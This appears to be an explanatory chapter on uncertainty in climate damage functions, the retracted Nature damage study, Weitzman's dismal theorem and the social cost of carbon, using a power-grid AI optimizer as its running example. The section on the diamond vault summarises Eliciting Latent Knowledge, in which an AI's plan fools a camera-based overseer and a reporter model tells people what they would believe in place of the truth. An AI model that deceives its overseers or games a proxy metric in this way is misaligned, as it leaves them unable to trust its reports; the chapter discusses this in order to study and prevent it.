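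### Comparing damage functions with recorded growth

Damage functions also apply to the present climate, so economists can test them against what has already happened. But nobody knows how economies would have grown without climate change. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) approximate that growth with the International Monetary Fund's five-year forecasts, because these make no systematic use of climate projections. They use many published damage functions to calculate the effect of each country's actual weather between 2011 and 2019, and add each result to the forecast. A good damage function should bring the forecast closer to actual growth.

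The best functions reduced the average error by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, or at most about 6 percent of the error. Even this may overstate how well they work, because the forecasts were too optimistic on average, and any formula that lowers most countries' forecasts a little will improve them, whether or not it has anything to do with the climate. Emmerling and colleagues say most of the improvement came from this effect, although a few functions also reduced the scatter of the errors around their average.

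The test was more informative about the most severe functions, which implied that several economies should have shrunk during the decade. Those economies did not shrink, which is good evidence that such functions overstate short-term damage, or at least its swings from year to year. Emmerling and colleagues add that this doesn't necessarily invalidate the long-term projections. Global warming averaged about 1 °C in their data, and at that level the older DICE curve and Weitzman's are practically identical.

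### How one country moved a global estimate

The most prominent of the severe estimates came from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published in *Nature* in April 2024. They estimated how temperature and rainfall affect growth in regions within countries. They then projected that world output would be 19 percent lower by mid-century than without further climate change, and 62 percent lower by 2100 if climate change went unchecked. A network of central banks and financial supervisors used the results in its climate scenarios.

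Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, found the problem by removing one country at a time from the data and repeating the calculation, as the Daily Herald reports. Removing Uzbekistan lowered the predicted loss from 19 to 6 percent for 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent for 2100, according to The Times of Central Asia. Removing any other country hardly changed the result.

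The errors were in Uzbekistan's economic data for 1995 to 1999, and the dataset showed the country's output falling by almost 90 percent in 2000. Regressions usually minimise the sum of squared errors, which gives extreme values a large influence. Missing one value by 90 percentage points adds as much to the sum as missing 900 values by 3 points each. The false collapse therefore distorts the fitted relation between weather and growth, and this error affects the projection for every country and every later year.

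Christof Schötz, who has worked at the same institute, separately argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction for correlation between neighbouring regions. These regions share an economy, so a hundred regions provide less evidence than a hundred independent observations would.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted the criticisms. They corrected the Uzbek data, added controls for anomalies and allowed for correlation between regions. Their mid-century estimate then fell only from 19 to 17 percent, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised*. The retraction note, as reproduced by the political blog Legal Insurrection (2025), gives two larger changes: the uncertainty range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent, and the probability that damages would differ between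 high and low emissions by 2050 fell from 99 to 90 percent.

*Nature* considered these changes too large for a correction, and the three retracted the study in December 2025. They told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not significantly altered their central estimates. They maintain that climate change does substantial economic damage and that this damage outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy. They will submit a new version for review, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

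Schötz told Retraction Watch that the new analysis still doesn't account for strong correlations between distant but economically linked regions. The Caspian Post's *Faulty Uzbekistan Data Undermines Dire Forecast in Climate Study* quotes Solomon Hsiang, who objects to changing the method after seeing the result: "Science doesn't work by adjusting experiments to get the answer you want." His objection has some merit, because the estimate depends heavily on how one repairs the error. Leaving out Uzbekistan gives 6 percent, while correcting its data and adding controls gives 17 percent. But the controls address a real weakness in the data, and other economists can now examine them.

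Anyone who fits a scoring formula to records can repeat the test that exposed the error. The grid operator might fit a formula for the harm from power cuts to records of twenty winters, then refit it twenty times, leaving out a different winter each time. If leaving out a particular winter changes the verdict on a schedule, somebody should check that winter's records, because the test doesn't show whether they are right. They may contain a typing error, or they may describe the only severe winter in the data, in which case they are the most useful records and dropping them would be a serious mistake.

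### The dispute in 2026

In February 2026, researchers at the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a report based on the judgement of more than 60 climate scientists. According to the university, it concludes that economic models understate the damage from higher levels of warming. Lead author Jesse Abrams says that beyond 2 °C "we're not dealing with manageable economic adjustments". The scientists expect much of the harm to come from heatwaves, floods and droughts, which barely change the global average temperature, and from failures that spread from one sector to another.

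The report's second criticism is that economic output is a poor measure of harm. Rebuilding after a flood adds to gross domestic product (GDP), even though people have only replaced what they lost. GDP also leaves out most of the harm from illness, death and ruined ecosystems. A damage function that predicts GDP perfectly could still rate a terrible outcome as mild.

The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the field in response to the retraction. It reports that the EDHEC economists' own projections, made from data without the Uzbek errors, agree with those of Kotz, Levermann and Wenz in sign and order of magnitude. This makes it less likely that the large losses came only from errors in one country's data. But agreement in order of magnitude is a loose standard, which 6 percent and 17 percent would also meet. Although it doesn't discuss the Exeter report, the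 article comes close to that report's position on tipping points, acknowledging that most of this literature omits them and that they could add substantially to the damage.

Emmerling and colleagues found the most severe functions too pessimistic, which seems to conflict with the Exeter report. But they tested warming of about 1 °C, while the report is mainly concerned with warming beyond 2 °C. Damage could easily be smaller now than the severe functions predict and larger later than DICE predicts, as on a curve shaped like Weitzman's. The scientists' judgement is not a measurement of that curve either, and climate scientists know more about floods than about how economies recover from them. Still, their judgement is a good reason not to approve a policy based on a mild curve alone.

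### A safety specification has a shape too

The operator's specification for the frost week allowed at most 0.1 hours of lost supply on average. This limit implies a damage function in which 40 hours without power is 40 times as bad as one hour, so a 1-in-400 chance of a 40-hour blackout counts the same as a certain cut of six minutes. Under the limit used for the mathematical proof, which allows at most a 0.5 percent probability of any power cut, a six-minute cut and a 40-hour cut count as equally bad.

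People write such rules with familiar cases in mind. Suppose the operator has good evidence on power cuts of up to three hours, and each hour costs about €10 million. A straight line fits this evidence, but so does a curve that becomes much steeper once batteries run down and houses get cold:

$$\text{linear: } 10h \qquad\qquad \text{steep: } 10h\left(1+\left(\frac{h}{20}\right)^3\right)$$

where $h$ is the length of the cut in hours and the result is in millions of euros.

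| Length of the cut | Linear | Steep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €10 million | €10 million |
| 3 hours | €30 million | €30.1 million |
| 12 hours | €120 million | €146 million |
| 40 hours | €400 million | €3,600 million |

One schedule would certainly cause two hours of cuts, which costs €20 million with either formula. Another has a 3 percent chance of a 40-hour blackout and otherwise causes no cuts. Its expected cost is €12 million with the linear formula and €108 million with the steep one. The operator can't tell from its evidence which schedule is better, because all of that evidence comes from cuts of three hours or less.

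An optimizer makes this worse. If it uses the linear formula when the steep one is correct, it will replace short outages with a small chance of a very long one whenever that lowers the average. The simulator's predictions may all be correct, so the methods for limiting model exploitation would not detect the error.

The operator can score each schedule with every remotely plausible formula that fits the evidence, and approve only schedules that pass under all of them. This works if the list of formulas is reasonable, but one extreme formula could block every schedule. Engineers can shorten the list with outside evidence, like the evidence from heat stress for 12 °C of warming. They know how long the batteries in phone masts last and how much fuel hospitals keep for their generators, so they can estimate where the curve must bend without having seen a 40-hour blackout.

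Another approach is to set a separate limit for long blackouts, such as a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for any cut longer than twelve hours. Somebody still has to choose that probability, but it is easier to discuss than an exponent of 3.

### When the camera still shows the diamond

A score can also go wrong because it measures a sign of the harm instead of the harm itself, as GDP does after a flood. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version. An AI system controls a vault that holds a diamond. Its world model predicts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and an optimizer searches for the plan whose predicted video looks best. In one such plan, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The prediction is correct, because the camera will show a diamond, so a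 person who approves plans by watching the predicted video will approve this one.

Adding cameras makes the trick harder, but a capable enough optimizer may find a plan that fools them all. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore look inside the world model. To predict the video well, the model may need to represent that the diamond is gone. They ask how to train a second program, a "reporter", to read this information and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

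The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases in which people already know the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the world model's information about the diamond into an answer. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly, but differ when the video is misleading, which is when the operator of the vault needs the truth. The two damage functions posed the same problem, since they agreed for mild warming just as the reporters agree on the training cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined several ways to favour the honest translator, but kept finding situations in which training could still produce the other reporter.

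Nobody has to tamper with anything for a grid check to make the same mistake. Suppose the specification refers to the hours of lost supply that the control room records. The meters report over a phone network whose batteries last eight hours, and the software counts missing reports as normal supply. A 40-hour blackout then appears in the records as an eight-hour one. A schedule with a 1 percent chance of such a blackout has an average of

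$$0.01 \times 40 = 0.4 \text{ hours}$$

of lost supply, four times the limit. The recorded average is only 0.08 hours, so the schedule passes.

This is fairly easy to fix in a hand-built simulator. The simulator calculates the power that reaches each district before it calculates what the meters report, so the specification can refer to the power itself. The operator can also have the program compare the two in every rollout and flag any schedule where they differ.

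A learned video model, like those researchers use to evaluate robots, may have no identifiable variable for "the cup is on the table". The judge gets only generated images, and a cup that has fallen behind a box can look much like one standing behind it. The checker can extend the rollout with an action that would expose the difference, such as having the robot reach behind the box and lift the cup. As with a separate judging model, this works best if the planner can't learn about the extra step.

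## Disasters that the model has never seen

Even a specification that refers to the power itself, with a separate limit for long blackouts, can catch only blackouts that occur in the rollouts. The rarest blackouts may not occur in any rollout, either because the operator ran too few or because the simulator can't produce them.

### What a clean record proves

As noted earlier, 1,000 rollouts without a blackout still leave open a risk of about 0.3 percent. In general, if each rollout ends in disaster with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ end well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean record leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, makes this probability 5 percent. For 3,000 rollouts,

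$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

Dividing three by the number of runs works for any long series of runs without a failure. To show that a schedule meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for cuts longer than twelve hours, the operator needs about 30,000 rollouts without such a cut, or about 47,000 if one occurs. A limit of 1 in a million requires 3 million rollouts without such a cut.

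A fast computer may manage that, but the bound covers only disasters that the simulator can produce. Suppose the simulator draws its weather from records of 40 winters. In 3,000 rollouts it uses each winter about 75 times and never produces a frost worse than the worst of the 40. For such a frost the operator has only 40 observations, so the same calculation allows a probability of up to 7 percent per winter, however many rollouts the operator runs.

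### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability has a second term:

$$r = (1-q)\,r_{\text{sound}} + q\,r_{\text{flawed}},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, and $r_{\text{sound}}$ and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ are the probabilities of disaster in the two cases. Suppose the simulator gives a risk of 1 in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that it is wrong in a way that matters, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

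$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{11}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The total risk of disaster is 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from model error. If the AI improves the schedule until the simulated risk is 1 in a billion, the total falls only to 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a serious model error instead lowers the total from 11 to 6 in a million, so the engineers' time is better spent looking for errors than running more rollouts.

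The 1 percent is an educated guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. Longer arguments also have more places for mistakes. One safety analysis for a particle collider in the United States put the yearly risk of a catastrophe below 2 in a billion, but the analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3 percent.

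That collider's safety case did contain a flaw that nobody noticed in its first five years of operation. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is real. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, however, the flaw hid a real danger. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

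The other guess, the risk if the model is wrong, is harder to make, though for a grid the historical record gives some help. After the Texas freeze, the fourth time in a decade that cold weather had threatened the grid, Utility Dive (2021) quoted Jeff Dennis of the trade group Advanced Energy Economy: "We can't think about these as black swan events anymore." If a simulator gives a probability of 1 in a million for trouble that has arisen every few winters, the risk if the model is wrong should be estimated from the record, and it may be far above 1 in 1,000.

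Uncertainty about the model could just as well lower a risk estimate near 50 percent as raise it, but an estimate of 1 in a million has almost no room to fall. The smallest estimates can rise by the largest factors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below $10^{-40}$. Even if the argument for that figure had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, and disaster had only a one-in-a-billion chance if it did fail, the risk would be $10^{-18}$, which is $10^{22}$ times larger.

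A second, independent model reduces the problem. If it also gives a risk of 1 in a million, and each model has a 1 percent chance of a serious error, both are wrong in only 1 of 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. But if the models share data, and the second is therefore wrong in half the cases where the first is, the total falls only to about 6 in a million.

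### Judging the extremes from five frosts

Model error doesn't require a missing mechanism. The simulator may have the right formula and too few data to fill it in.

Suppose an operator has five past hard frosts from which to estimate the error in its demand forecasts. The errors average zero, with an estimated standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and the schedule holds 5,000 MW in reserve to cover them. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the 1,000 MW is exactly right, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve once in 3.5 million hard frosts. But with only five frosts to go on, the true standard deviation might well be 1,500 MW. Averaging over the standard deviations consistent with the data replaces the normal distribution with a wider one, Student's $t$, and raises the probability to about 1 in 490. With 30 past frosts and the same estimate, it would be about 1 in 85,000.

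A simulator that treats the standard deviation of 1,000 MW as exact will almost certainly show no such shortfall in 3,000 rollouts. If it instead draws a new one for each rollout from the range that fits the data, it will show about six. The operator can make this change without new observations.

Data from the middle of a distribution barely show whether its tails are fat or thin. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve to the same two estimates of the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Both curves give a 50 percent chance of at least 3 °C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5 °C. The fat-tailed curve gives a 6 percent chance of at least 6 °C, and the thin-tailed curve gives 2 percent. For at least 10 °C, the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4 percent and the thin-tailed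 curve gives 7 in 10 million.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, draws a startling conclusion from the same kind of uncertainty. In its simplest form, the argument for what Weitzman named the *dismal theorem* goes like this:

1. Let $C$ be future consumption per person, with today's consumption equal to 1, and let $y = \ln C$. Suppose $y$ follows a normal distribution with a known mean but an unknown spread.
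2. Economists have to learn the spread from a limited number of observations, which always leave some probability that it is much larger than it looks.
3. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a fat-tailed distribution $f(y)$, which shrinks only as a power of $|y|$ when consumption collapses.
4. One more unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little. Economists often set its value at $C^{-\eta} = e^{-\eta y}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk.
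5. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is therefore proportional to

$$\int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy = \infty,$$

because an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

Suppose $\eta = 2$ and the tail shrinks with the tenth power of $|y|$. A fall from a tenth of today's consumption to a hundredth doubles $|y|$, which divides $f$ by 1,024 and makes an extra unit of consumption 100 times more valuable. A further fall to a ten-thousandth divides $f$ by another 1,024, but the value rises 10,000-fold, and at the next doubling it rises 100-million-fold. More data make the tail steeper, which only postpones the point where the value grows faster than the probability shrinks.

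This result holds for any $\eta$ above zero. If $\eta$ is greater than 1, the expected loss also has no finite bound. Read literally, the theorem implies that people should give up nearly all their income to make climate change slightly less likely to ruin them.

Weitzman doesn't recommend that, and shows that the infinity disappears if consumption cannot fall below some floor. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilization. If they value avoiding it at 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's level, and with $\eta = 2$ an extra unit of consumption there is worth 10,000 times as much as one today. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 percent and the extra unit is worth a million times as much. The answer is finite, but it may depend heavily on the value people place on avoiding the end of civilization, which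 nobody knows.

### How narrow are the conditions?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. It needs an infinite loss at zero consumption, which would oblige the world to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. It also needs a very fat tail. If consumption itself has the fat tail, instead of its logarithm, the expected value of an extra unit stays finite as long as

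$$\eta < k + 1,$$

where a smaller $k$ means a fatter tail.

To estimate $k$, Nordhaus collected the falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries since 1950. For all falls above about 15 percent, $k$ was 4.2, so only a risk aversion above 5.2 would cause trouble, which is higher than economists usually find. This evidence is useful, but it is weaker for the most extreme falls. For falls of more than 70 percent, $k$ was only 2.4, which lowers that threshold to 3.4, and the largest of these falls all happened in Liberia. Six decades of wars and slumps are also a limited record, and may be a poor guide to warming that no economy has gone through.

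Nordhaus also criticizes Weitzman's rough estimate of a 5 percent chance of at least 10 °C of warming and a 1 percent chance of at least 20 °C. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, which exaggerates the uncertainty if the studies are at least partly independent. Nordhaus uses ice cores to derive an upper limit of about 12 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Millner (2013) answers in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that an upper limit on warming doesn't limit the loss, because consumption could reach zero well before warming reaches that limit. Millner accepts that the fat tail depends on assumptions made before seeing any data, and that another respectable starting assumption would give a thin tail.

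Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best. A grid operator choosing a schedule can likewise ignore meteorite strikes, because they are equally likely under every schedule. But Millner shows that the problem can return when a policy changes the odds of catastrophe without eliminating it, as cutting emissions would. Of the objections, Millner finds only the one about infinite loss convincing, and notes that it still leaves people to decide how bad a catastrophe is.

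Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, assumes that the value of an extra unit stops rising once warming passes some catastrophic level. Pindyck then compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5 °C. With Pindyck's formulas and $\eta = 2$, the expected value of an extra unit, compared with 1 if there is no warming, is:

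| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30 °C | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

In the first row, the thin tail gives the stronger case for cutting emissions because it makes moderately bad warming more likely. Pindyck is therefore right that a fat tail doesn't automatically justify a stricter policy. But the table also supports Weitzman, because once the cap reaches 10 °C, the thin-tailed figure stays close to 13, while the fat-tailed one more than doubles between 10 and 30 °C.

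### A test on three climate-economy models

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2021), Anthoff and Tol looked for such tails in the output of DICE, PAGE and FUND. They ran each model 100,000 times with different inputs and recorded the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They then used the largest results to estimate a *tail index*, which measures how quickly extreme values become rare. If the index is below 1, the distribution has no average, and the average of the runs never settles on a value as more runs are added.

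Using their standard estimator, Anthoff and Tol found an index of at least 6.5 for DICE and between 3.2 and 3.7 for PAGE, so both have thin tails. For FUND, the index was between 0.5 and 0.8 when the welfare of later generations was discounted by 0.1 percent a year, and above 2 when it was discounted by 3 percent. They also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers and found an index slightly above 1, but it was too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

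The test is good at showing that an average is meaningless. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the average can be trusted, because the test examines a model's output and not the climate. PAGE, for example, draws its inputs from distributions with fixed minimums and maximums, so its builders excluded extreme inputs before the first run. Anthoff and Tol recommend running such tests before using a model's results for policy.

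For a power grid, the infinity drops out at once, because the number of customers limits the harm. What survives is the argument about learning from few observations, and the warning that an average can depend mainly on the cases people know least about. Nordhaus suggests a simple check for this, which is to keep including rarer events and see whether the answer settles. Suppose a schedule can lead to four kinds of blackout:

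| Probability in the week | Cost if it happens | Expected cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €30 million | €0.30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | €146 million | €0.45 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | €3,600 million | €0.81 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | €100,000 million | €1.81 million |

The total is still rising at the last row. In 3,000 rollouts, the last two kinds of blackout would probably never occur, so the operator would see only a quarter of the expected cost.

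### Making the bad cases happen

The operator can hold the schedule fixed and have an optimizer search for weather and breakdowns that make it fail, rather than wait for a disaster to turn up at random. Such a search over ERCOT's own scenarios would have found the 3,927 MW shortfall that ERCOT never calculated. The search doesn't estimate how likely these disasters are, and some will result from errors in the simulator. These false alarms are safer than missed disasters because an engineer can examine and dismiss them. But if the simulator treats the gas supply as a fixed input, no search will find a blackout that starts with a gas shortage.

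*Importance sampling* does give a probability. The program draws rare events far more often than they occur, then gives each run a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose a blackout requires a large gas plant to fail and the wind to drop, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the program gives each event a probability of one half, about a quarter of the runs end in a blackout. Each of those runs gets a weight of

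$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^2 = 0.000004,$$

and the estimated risk is a quarter of that, or 1 in a million. A thousand such runs are as precise as about 330 million ordinary ones. The estimate is still only as good as the simulator's probabilities, however. If the same mass of cold air causes both events, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000, and the program would report the wrong figure very precisely. A mechanism that the simulator lacks has a probability of zero, which no weighting can change.

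In a *stress test*, people impose the damage directly, without specifying its cause, so this method is the best of the three when the model is missing a mechanism. An operator who has never considered that gas wells need electricity can still remove half of the gas-fired capacity for two days and see what happens. Past disasters suggest how much damage to impose. According to FERC and NERC, the outages in Texas averaged nearly half of the grid's record winter peak of 69,871 MW for more than two days.

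The operator can also run the test backwards, removing capacity until the schedule fails, and then ask the engineers what could cause a loss of that size. If the schedule fails after losing 9,000 MW, an engineer may remember that plants totaling 10,000 MW depend on the same two pipelines. The test still misses any effects of the loss that the simulator leaves out. For example, if rotating power cuts would shut down more gas wells but the simulator doesn't model this, the simulated grid will recover too quickly in every run.

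### Limits on what cannot be undone

A limit on irreversible actions doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of a disaster. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* describes how ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of rolling blackouts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Operators can make that decision from the state of the grid, whether plants are offline because of frozen valves, a lack of fuel or a fault that nobody has seen before. They can reverse the cuts within minutes, while a collapsed grid may take days or weeks to restart.

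For the frost week, the operator might forbid any schedule that empties the reservoir or uses up the fuel at plants that could restart the grid after a total blackout. The AI could not break these limits to save money, even if doing so looked safe in the simulator. The limits would make the schedule somewhat more expensive in every ordinary week.

Someone still has to know which actions are irreversible. Cutting power to a district looks easy to undo, but if a gas processing plant there freezes during the outage, restoring the power won't restore the gas supply. A cautious operator can treat an action as irreversible until someone has undone it under similar conditions. That rule can't settle every decision in a cold spell, because doing nothing may also have irreversible effects.

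### Paying for protection without a reliable probability

Suppose a larger reserve for the frost week costs €400,000 and would prevent a 40-hour blackout costing €3.6 billion. With a risk of 11 in a million, the expected saving is only about €40,000, and an operator who goes by expected value would refuse. The risk figure is mostly guesswork, though, so it makes more sense to ask how large the risk would have to be:

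$$\frac{€400{,}000}{€3{,}600{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}000}.$$

The operator would need about 27,000 comparable weeks without a blackout to show from experience that the risk is lower than this. No grid has such a record, so the operator has to decide whether other evidence justifies that much confidence. Homeowners face a similar choice when they buy insurance, and they knowingly pay more than their expected loss because they couldn't afford a fire.

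This reasoning risks justifying any precaution against any imaginable disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking even unlikely catastrophes seriously, considers this objection in the case of AI and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer the objection more generally. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and since neither has a plausible mechanism, the two risks cancel. The risk of a gas shortage in a hard frost doesn't cancel this way, because such shortages have a plausible mechanism and have happened before.

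Measures against even plausible disasters compete for the same money. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of national income if it were the only one. Spending that much on all twelve would take 120 percent of national income. Pindyck adds that insurance can be worthwhile without a fat tail if the probability and the loss are large enough and some measure reduces one of them.

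The operator should therefore prefer protection that works against many causes. A larger reserve helps with frozen valves, a broken pipeline or a bad demand forecast, as long as the reserve plants don't depend on the same pipeline. It may do nothing against a voltage failure like the one in Spain, and separate protection against that has to come out of the same budget.

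## Reporting the result without false precision

The person deciding whether to pay for a larger reserve probably won't look at 3,000 rollouts. They get a summary, often a single number, which doesn't show which inputs were measured and which were somebody's judgement. *False precision* means reporting a result more exactly than the knowledge behind it allows.

The social cost of carbon is an example of how a single number can obscure the assumptions behind it. It estimates the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and US agencies used it to decide whether regulations were worth their cost. Economists calculate it by running an integrated assessment model twice, with slightly higher emissions the second time, and comparing the damage year by year. Most of the extra damage comes decades or centuries later, so they also have to decide how much weight to give future losses today.

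### What goes into a discount rate

At a discount rate $R$, a loss $t$ years from now counts for its amount divided by $(1+R)^t$. The usual formula for the rate is

$$R = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person. As in the dismal theorem, $\eta$ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The other term, $\delta$, gives people's welfare less weight merely because they live later.

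Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, chose very different values:

| | $\delta$ | $\eta$ | $g$ | $R$ | Value today of $1 million lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

At 2 percent, the same loss is worth about $138,000 today. Pindyck reports that Nordhaus's analysis implied a social cost of carbon of around $20 a tonne or less, while Stern's implied more than $200. The two economists also disagreed about warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions, but their different discount rates explain most of the gap.

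Evidence can correct a forecast of growth, but it can't settle $\delta$. Stern set it near zero because he held that people don't matter less for being born later. Nordhaus chose values that match returns in financial markets. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), which set the first lasting US figure, notes that in a simple model of saving, Stern's values imply people would save 93 percent of their income. Stern replied that allowing for technical progress lowers that percentage. In any case, how much people save for themselves doesn't determine what they owe to later generations.

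Even the direction of $\eta$'s effect depends on the calculation. A higher $\eta$ makes a catastrophe count for more in the dismal theorem, but it also raises the discount rate, which makes future losses count for less. Pindyck finds that the second effect is larger in most models unless $\eta$ is above about 4.

An AI planner's discount factor $\gamma$ has the same function as $R$. The earlier factor of 0.9 per hour is equivalent to a discount rate of about 11 percent per hour. An engineer may have chosen such a factor only to make training stable, but it also determines how much weight the planner gives to later customers.

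### From $21 a tonne to no official figure

Before 2009, US agencies chose their own values. One fuel economy rule used $2 a tonne for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. In 2010 the working group settled on a central estimate of $21, using a discount rate of 3 percent and the average of three models. Averaging its results over five economic scenarios gives these figures for each model:

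| Discount rate | DICE | PAGE | FUND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9 | $7 | −$1 | $5 |
| 3% | $28 | $30 | $6 | $21 |
| 2.5% | $42 | $49 | $14 | $35 |

At 3 percent, two of the models give nearly $30 and the third gives $6, so none is close to $21. At 5 percent, FUND even shows a slight benefit from an extra tonne. The working group published the separate results and stressed the importance of the full range, but its summary table gave the central figure as $21.4, to the nearest ten cents.

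The official figure then changed several times:

| Published | Central figure per tonne | Discount rate | Emissions in | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | 2010 | Worldwide |
| 2013 | $33, later corrected to $32 | 3% | 2010 | Worldwide |
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7 | 3% to 7% | varies | United States |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | 2020 | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | 2020 | Worldwide |

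The rise in 2013 came from new versions of the three models, according to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013). The discount rates stayed the same. *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) explains that the $51 was the earlier estimate adjusted for inflation. The last figure comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which also gives $120 at a discount rate of 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent.

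The almost fourfold increase from $51 to $190 reflects a lower discount rate as well as higher estimates of damage. The older method gave about $76 at a discount rate of 2.5 percent after inflation, and the new one gave $120 at a similar rate, an increase by a factor of 1.6. The lower discount rate accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4, though even this split is rough because the EPA's new rates also vary with economic growth. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defends the lower rate on the grounds that market interest rates had changed since the government calculated the 3 percent rate in 2003. That is a good reason if you think market rates should determine the discount rate.

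In 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order. A White House memo (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*) ended the policy of keeping a uniform federal estimate and told agencies not to put a money value on emissions, because the uncertainties are "too great". Some states may still use such an estimate. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that a governor's new energy plan refers to the social cost of carbon.

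### Random draws from unknown equations

A common way to avoid false precision is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. Researchers give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw values at random, run the model thousands of times and report the spread of results. The working group ran each of its three models 10,000 times in each of the five scenarios, for a total of 150,000 runs per discount rate.

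*The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) argues that drawing a model's inputs from probability distributions "would buy us nothing". Researchers don't know the right distributions, and distributions with the same average and variance can still give very different answers. They also don't know the right equations, and drawing more input values can't correct those.

Suppose researchers believe that 3 °C of warming would reduce output by 2 to 4 percent. They draw values from this range and calculate the loss at 6 °C. Every result lies between 8 and 16 percent if they assume that damage grows with the square of the temperature, and between 16 and 32 percent if they assume that it grows with the cube. The two ranges meet only at 16 percent, so reporting either one alone would hide the uncertainty about how damage grows with temperature.

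Pindyck's deeper worry is that a complicated simulation gives an opinion "a veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compares such simulations with the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted that the world would soon run out of key resources but left out how rising prices lead people to use less and find substitutes. He thinks many people trusted the predictions partly because they came from a computer.

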